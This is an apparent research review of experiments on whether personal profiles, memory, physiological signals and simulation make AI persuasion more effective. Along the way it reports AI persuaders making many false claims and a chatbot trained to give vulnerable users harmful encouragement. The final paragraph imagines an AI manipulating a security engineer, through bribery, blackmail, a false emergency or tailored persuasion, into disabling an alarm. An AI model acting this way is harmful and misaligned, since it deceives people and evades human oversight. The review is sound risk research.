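| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

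Even without a profile, a model could learn something about the person from what they typed. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. Part of that advantage may have come from answering people's actual objections, as Mercier expected, though a conversation also has room for more arguments. The 0.43 points are therefore what a profile added to a conversation that was already somewhat tailored to the person.

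The average could also hide large differences between people. The conversations shifted attitudes by about 9.4 points on average. If a profile doubled that shift for one person in twenty and added nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be about 0.47 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their result is strong evidence that a profile adds little for most people on political issues, but it can't rule out a large effect on a few.

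Information helped most consistently. In comparisons between different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two strategies that depend on understanding the listener: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the person's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the person's views. The most recent models in the study date from early 2025, and newer ones might use these strategies more skilfully.

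The extra information was often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the proportion that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because a Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, conversations shifted attitudes by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

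A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, much less remained after five to ten months.

### Choosing the best of a dozen replies

Using the reward model in these experiments was a weak version of rehearsing messages on a simulated listener, because the model scored each draft without simulating what the person would say next. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations with thousands of other people to predict, from a conversation so far, how much a person's view would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

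Even so, using the reward model to choose replies raised the effect of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The chosen replies contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that the reward model added to open models, so it had probably learned to select for more than the number of facts.

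A simple formula gives an idea of what a better search could add. Suppose the true effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predicted effects correlate with the true ones at r. Choosing the reply with the highest prediction then beats choosing at random by about

r × σ × m(n),

where m(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. This is about 1.6 for 12 drafts and 3.9 for 10,000, so increasing the number of drafts more than eight-hundredfold would multiply the gain by only about 2.4. Doubling the correlation would double it. An AI that could predict Ann's reactions much more accurately would therefore benefit, but only if the drafts differed enough in how they affected her. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts were too similar, which in the formula means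 a small σ.

The formula's assumption of a bell curve may be wrong. If a few rare messages worked far better than the rest, as in the argument from undiscovered illusions, a search through 10,000 drafts could gain much more than the formula predicts, and a search through 12 would almost never find one of them. But the experiment did test whether knowing more about the listener improved the choice between ordinary drafts, and giving the reward model the person's profile added less than one point.

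### Debates against GPT-4

A well-known experiment seems to show a much larger benefit from personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, according to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper on the same experiment. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal data, participants' odds of moving towards their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people.

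That figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The published article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but the researchers disclosed a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that the personal data helped GPT-4, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit either.

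Salvi and colleagues' design also differed from that of Hackenburg and colleagues in ways that could affect the result. Salvi and colleagues assigned each participant a side, so some people had to defend a position they didn't hold, and each stage of the debate had a time limit. The topics included low-stakes ones, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The profile contained demographic facts and a party, but not the participant's reasons for their opinion. The most important difference is probably sample size. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates for each combination of opponent and data, too few to detect a small benefit reliably. The two results are compatible, because the interval Salvi and colleagues report includes very small benefits, though only near its lower end.

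*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It also leaves open whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved a personalised AI, and that one came from the GPT-4 debates.

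### Facts that bear on the decision

A profile may help more when it contains facts that matter to the choice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and were chosen so that any ranking was defensible. Participants then discussed their choice with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance, and ranked the companies again.

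For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their circumstances and values. It might use someone's age to discuss how long they could wait for a return, or their income to discuss how much they could afford to lose. In this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also moved closer to the AI's ranking and noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy, likeable or correct. Separately, the AI adapted its style to some participants' personalities, but this had no reliable effect on their rankings.

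This is some of the best recent evidence that personalisation can matter, but the participants were choosing between options that were hard to separate, and they didn't invest any money. The personal arguments also had no detectable effect on how likely participants said they were to invest in the AI's top-ranked company. Rahman and colleagues didn't give anyone arguments written for a similar person. If Ben's arguments would have worked equally well on Ann, the AI was using knowledge of people like Ann, which is consistent with the second view.

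Personal details that have nothing to do with the decision can make an AI less persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and a GPT-5.4 assistant gave prepared arguments that the experts were exaggerating. Some participants received explanations with references to their work, studies or hobbies and analogies drawn from them. Others received a warm version with praise and emojis, both, or neither.

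The plain version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal references or warmth alone made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. The personal references made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about floods or budgets, which may have diluted the arguments. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that personal references seemed out of place in a neutral tone but natural in a warm one. The version of the assistant had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

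The two experiments used the same model but different kinds of personal information. An investor's age and income are reasons to prefer one kind of investment to another, but a nurse's job isn't a reason to approve a flood budget, even if the assistant explains flood risk by comparing it to a hospital ward. This difference would also fit the experiment in which o3 seemed to do much better when it could see what people valued about the proposals they were considering.

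Using the wrong information about a reader can make a message less persuasive. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two experiments in which people read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Either people or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite profile.

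In the first experiment, with 658 people, matching posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, a matching post received 13.7% of the reader's bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. It is unclear why the results differed. The human writers in the second experiment had written for people like themselves, but the AI's posts were the same in both.

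Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's matching posts almost exactly as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale), and its mismatched posts less persuasive (4.55). By this measure, an AI would gain nothing from a perfect profile, and it would do worse than with no profile if it sometimes mistook an elderly conservative for a young progressive. The mismatches were extreme, however, and an error about one trait would probably reduce persuasiveness less.

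Results for messages that match the recipient's personality are also mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across four studies with 1,788 people that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), AI advertisements aimed at people's personalities did no better than ones by human experts, while AI advertisements that used general principles, such as appeals to authority or popularity, won 59.1% of the comparisons with human ones. Both of these comparisons were between AI and human writers, so they are only indirect evidence of how much personality matching contributed.

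### Heart rate and pupil size

Harari imagined a bracelet that would reveal people's reactions from inside their bodies. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler version with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

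People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations (53%) where it had the measurements, compared with 12 of the 46 (26%) where it didn't. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. This looks like a much larger benefit than a written profile usually provides, but with only 24 participants the estimate is very uncertain.

When the chatbot had the measurements, the researchers also told it to infer the person's emotional state and choose a suitable tone. Without the measurements, it didn't get that instruction. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had both, with a question mark in about 68% of its replies, compared with 92% when it had neither. A more assertive style might explain some or all of the extra persuasion, even if the chatbot learned nothing useful from anyone's pupils.

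In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all comparisons when the chatbot had both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The measurements therefore affected how the chatbot wrote, but this doesn't show that it judged the emotions correctly. Researchers could test this by secretly giving it another participant's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the benefit would come from the change in style and not from recognising the person's emotions.

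Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the chatbot that had those measurements as 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. After they found out, this advantage fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. There was no clear change in how far people's opinions moved, though a study this small could easily have missed one. Because everyone learned about the measurements halfway through, tiredness or familiarity could also have contributed to the drop in ratings.

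### Memory and longer relationships

An assistant that someone uses every day can learn far more about them than a short profile contains, and they have time to come to trust it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of knowledge and time by having 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and the third had neither.

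People felt closer to the AI as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful, but the increases were equal in all three groups. After the first conversation, people with a personalised AI said they were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one. The instructions to personalise were probably responsible, because this was true even of the version with memory, which had nothing to remember yet. Willingness to follow the AI's advice rose over the week in all three groups.

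Memory may have had some smaller effects. People in all groups disclosed more about themselves each day, and disclosure rose fastest with the AI that remembered them. In a separate task at the end, people whose AI remembered them also accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Both results came from unplanned analyses, so they need repeating. If the disclosure result is real, memory could help an AI learn about someone by encouraging them to talk, as well as by storing what they say.

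Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), who varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user and whether it could access earlier chats. Relationship-seeking behaviour affected users' attachment to the chatbot. Access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on users' social and emotional health, though it made users more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

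Other studies link emotional dependence more closely to users' initial attitudes and how much they use the chatbot than to how well it understands them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who already trusted the chatbot and felt socially attracted to it became more dependent. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews evidence that people who spend longer talking to chatbots tend to be lonelier and more dependent on them. Loneliness could be a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

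*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found 25 cases in conversations with companion chatbots where emotional dependence occurred together with harm within the relationship. One participant kept confiding in a chatbot while saying how sad it was to have nobody else. A person in that position might follow bad advice because they have no one to check it with, even if the chatbot understands them poorly.

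Developers are now designing systems that would use a long history with someone to persuade them. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several kinds of memory about each persona it talks to, covering conversations from different years. The agent records which strategies worked, which points were conceded, and an estimate of how persuaded the persona is. If Ann once gave in when a salesman mentioned resale value, such a system could start there next time. A good salesman could do the same from his notes, and neither would need a model of how Ann thinks. Five days with an AI adviser are too short to show how much this advantage could grow over several years.

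### Persuading a simulated person

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a detailed profile helps an AI persuade someone, but on simulated people. Ten language models tried to change the opinions, outlook or behaviour of characters played by another model, DeepSeek-v3.2. In the debates, giving the persuaders the characters' profiles raised their scores by 18.24% on average, and inaccurate profiles had little effect.

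This probably overstates the benefit for real people. The profile given to the persuader is the same description that the simulated person was instructed to follow, so it contains almost everything there is to know about the character, and nobody has such a description of Ann. DeepSeek-v3.2 also judged whether the persuasion had worked, and its judgements may reflect how well a reply suits the profile more than whether it would change a person's mind.

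The researchers also checked how realistic the simulations were. They took debates from a Reddit forum where the original posters had marked replies that changed their minds, removed each poster's last message, and had a simulated poster write a new one. A judge model then scored how persuaded the simulated poster seemed. A debate that had changed the real poster's mind would score higher than one that hadn't about 67% of the time if the simulation had a description of the poster, and about 61% of the time without one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Knowing the person improved the simulation, but it was still far less accurate than an AI would need to pick one effective message among thousands.

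None of the experiments with human participants described here chose messages by simulating each person in detail. To test that approach, researchers could model each volunteer from months of the volunteer's own messages, then use the model to choose between thousands of persuasive drafts. Other volunteers would receive either a message chosen with a model of someone who had similar traits and opinions, or the message that worked best on people in general. The researchers would also need to measure something that mattered to the volunteers, such as whether they cancelled a subscription or changed their pension, and measure it again months later.

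### What a manipulator needs to know

Removing personal profiles would do little to weaken AI persuasion on political issues. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average gain from personalisation was less than a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. Without personalisation, a campaign could still shift many people's views, at least temporarily, by having an AI talk to millions of them and telling it to use plenty of facts. Checking the accuracy of the AI's claims, or restricting training that rewards persuasion, would probably achieve more than limiting personal data.

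An adviser with no insight into people can also persuade them largely through trust, for example when they have stopped checking its answers. Results from Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people come to see an AI as competent and close mainly by using it, so a company could build this kind of trust with an assistant that had no memory.

Exploiting vulnerable people requires only a little personal information. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained only had to identify which simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. If people who already trust a chatbot are the most likely to become dependent on it, a company could find many of them with a short questionnaire. Preventing a system from sorting users by loneliness or gullibility could remove much of this danger, even though the system would argue just as well.

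Close decisions are another case where a profile may be enough. The investors in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues changed their rankings more often when the AI used a few facts about their lives, but they rated the AI almost the same. A company that monitored only users' trust in its adviser would have missed the effect. To detect it, the company would have to compare the decisions of users who received personalised advice with those of users who didn't.

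Detailed insight into a person would matter most when a manipulator needs that particular person to do something they have good reasons to refuse. If only one security engineer can disable an alarm, an AI that wants it disabled can't try someone else. General methods such as bribery, blackmail or a false emergency might still work. If they failed, the AI would have to learn what would convince this engineer, perhaps over months of conversation. An experiment that averages results from nine-minute conversations with thousands of strangers could easily miss an ability like that.
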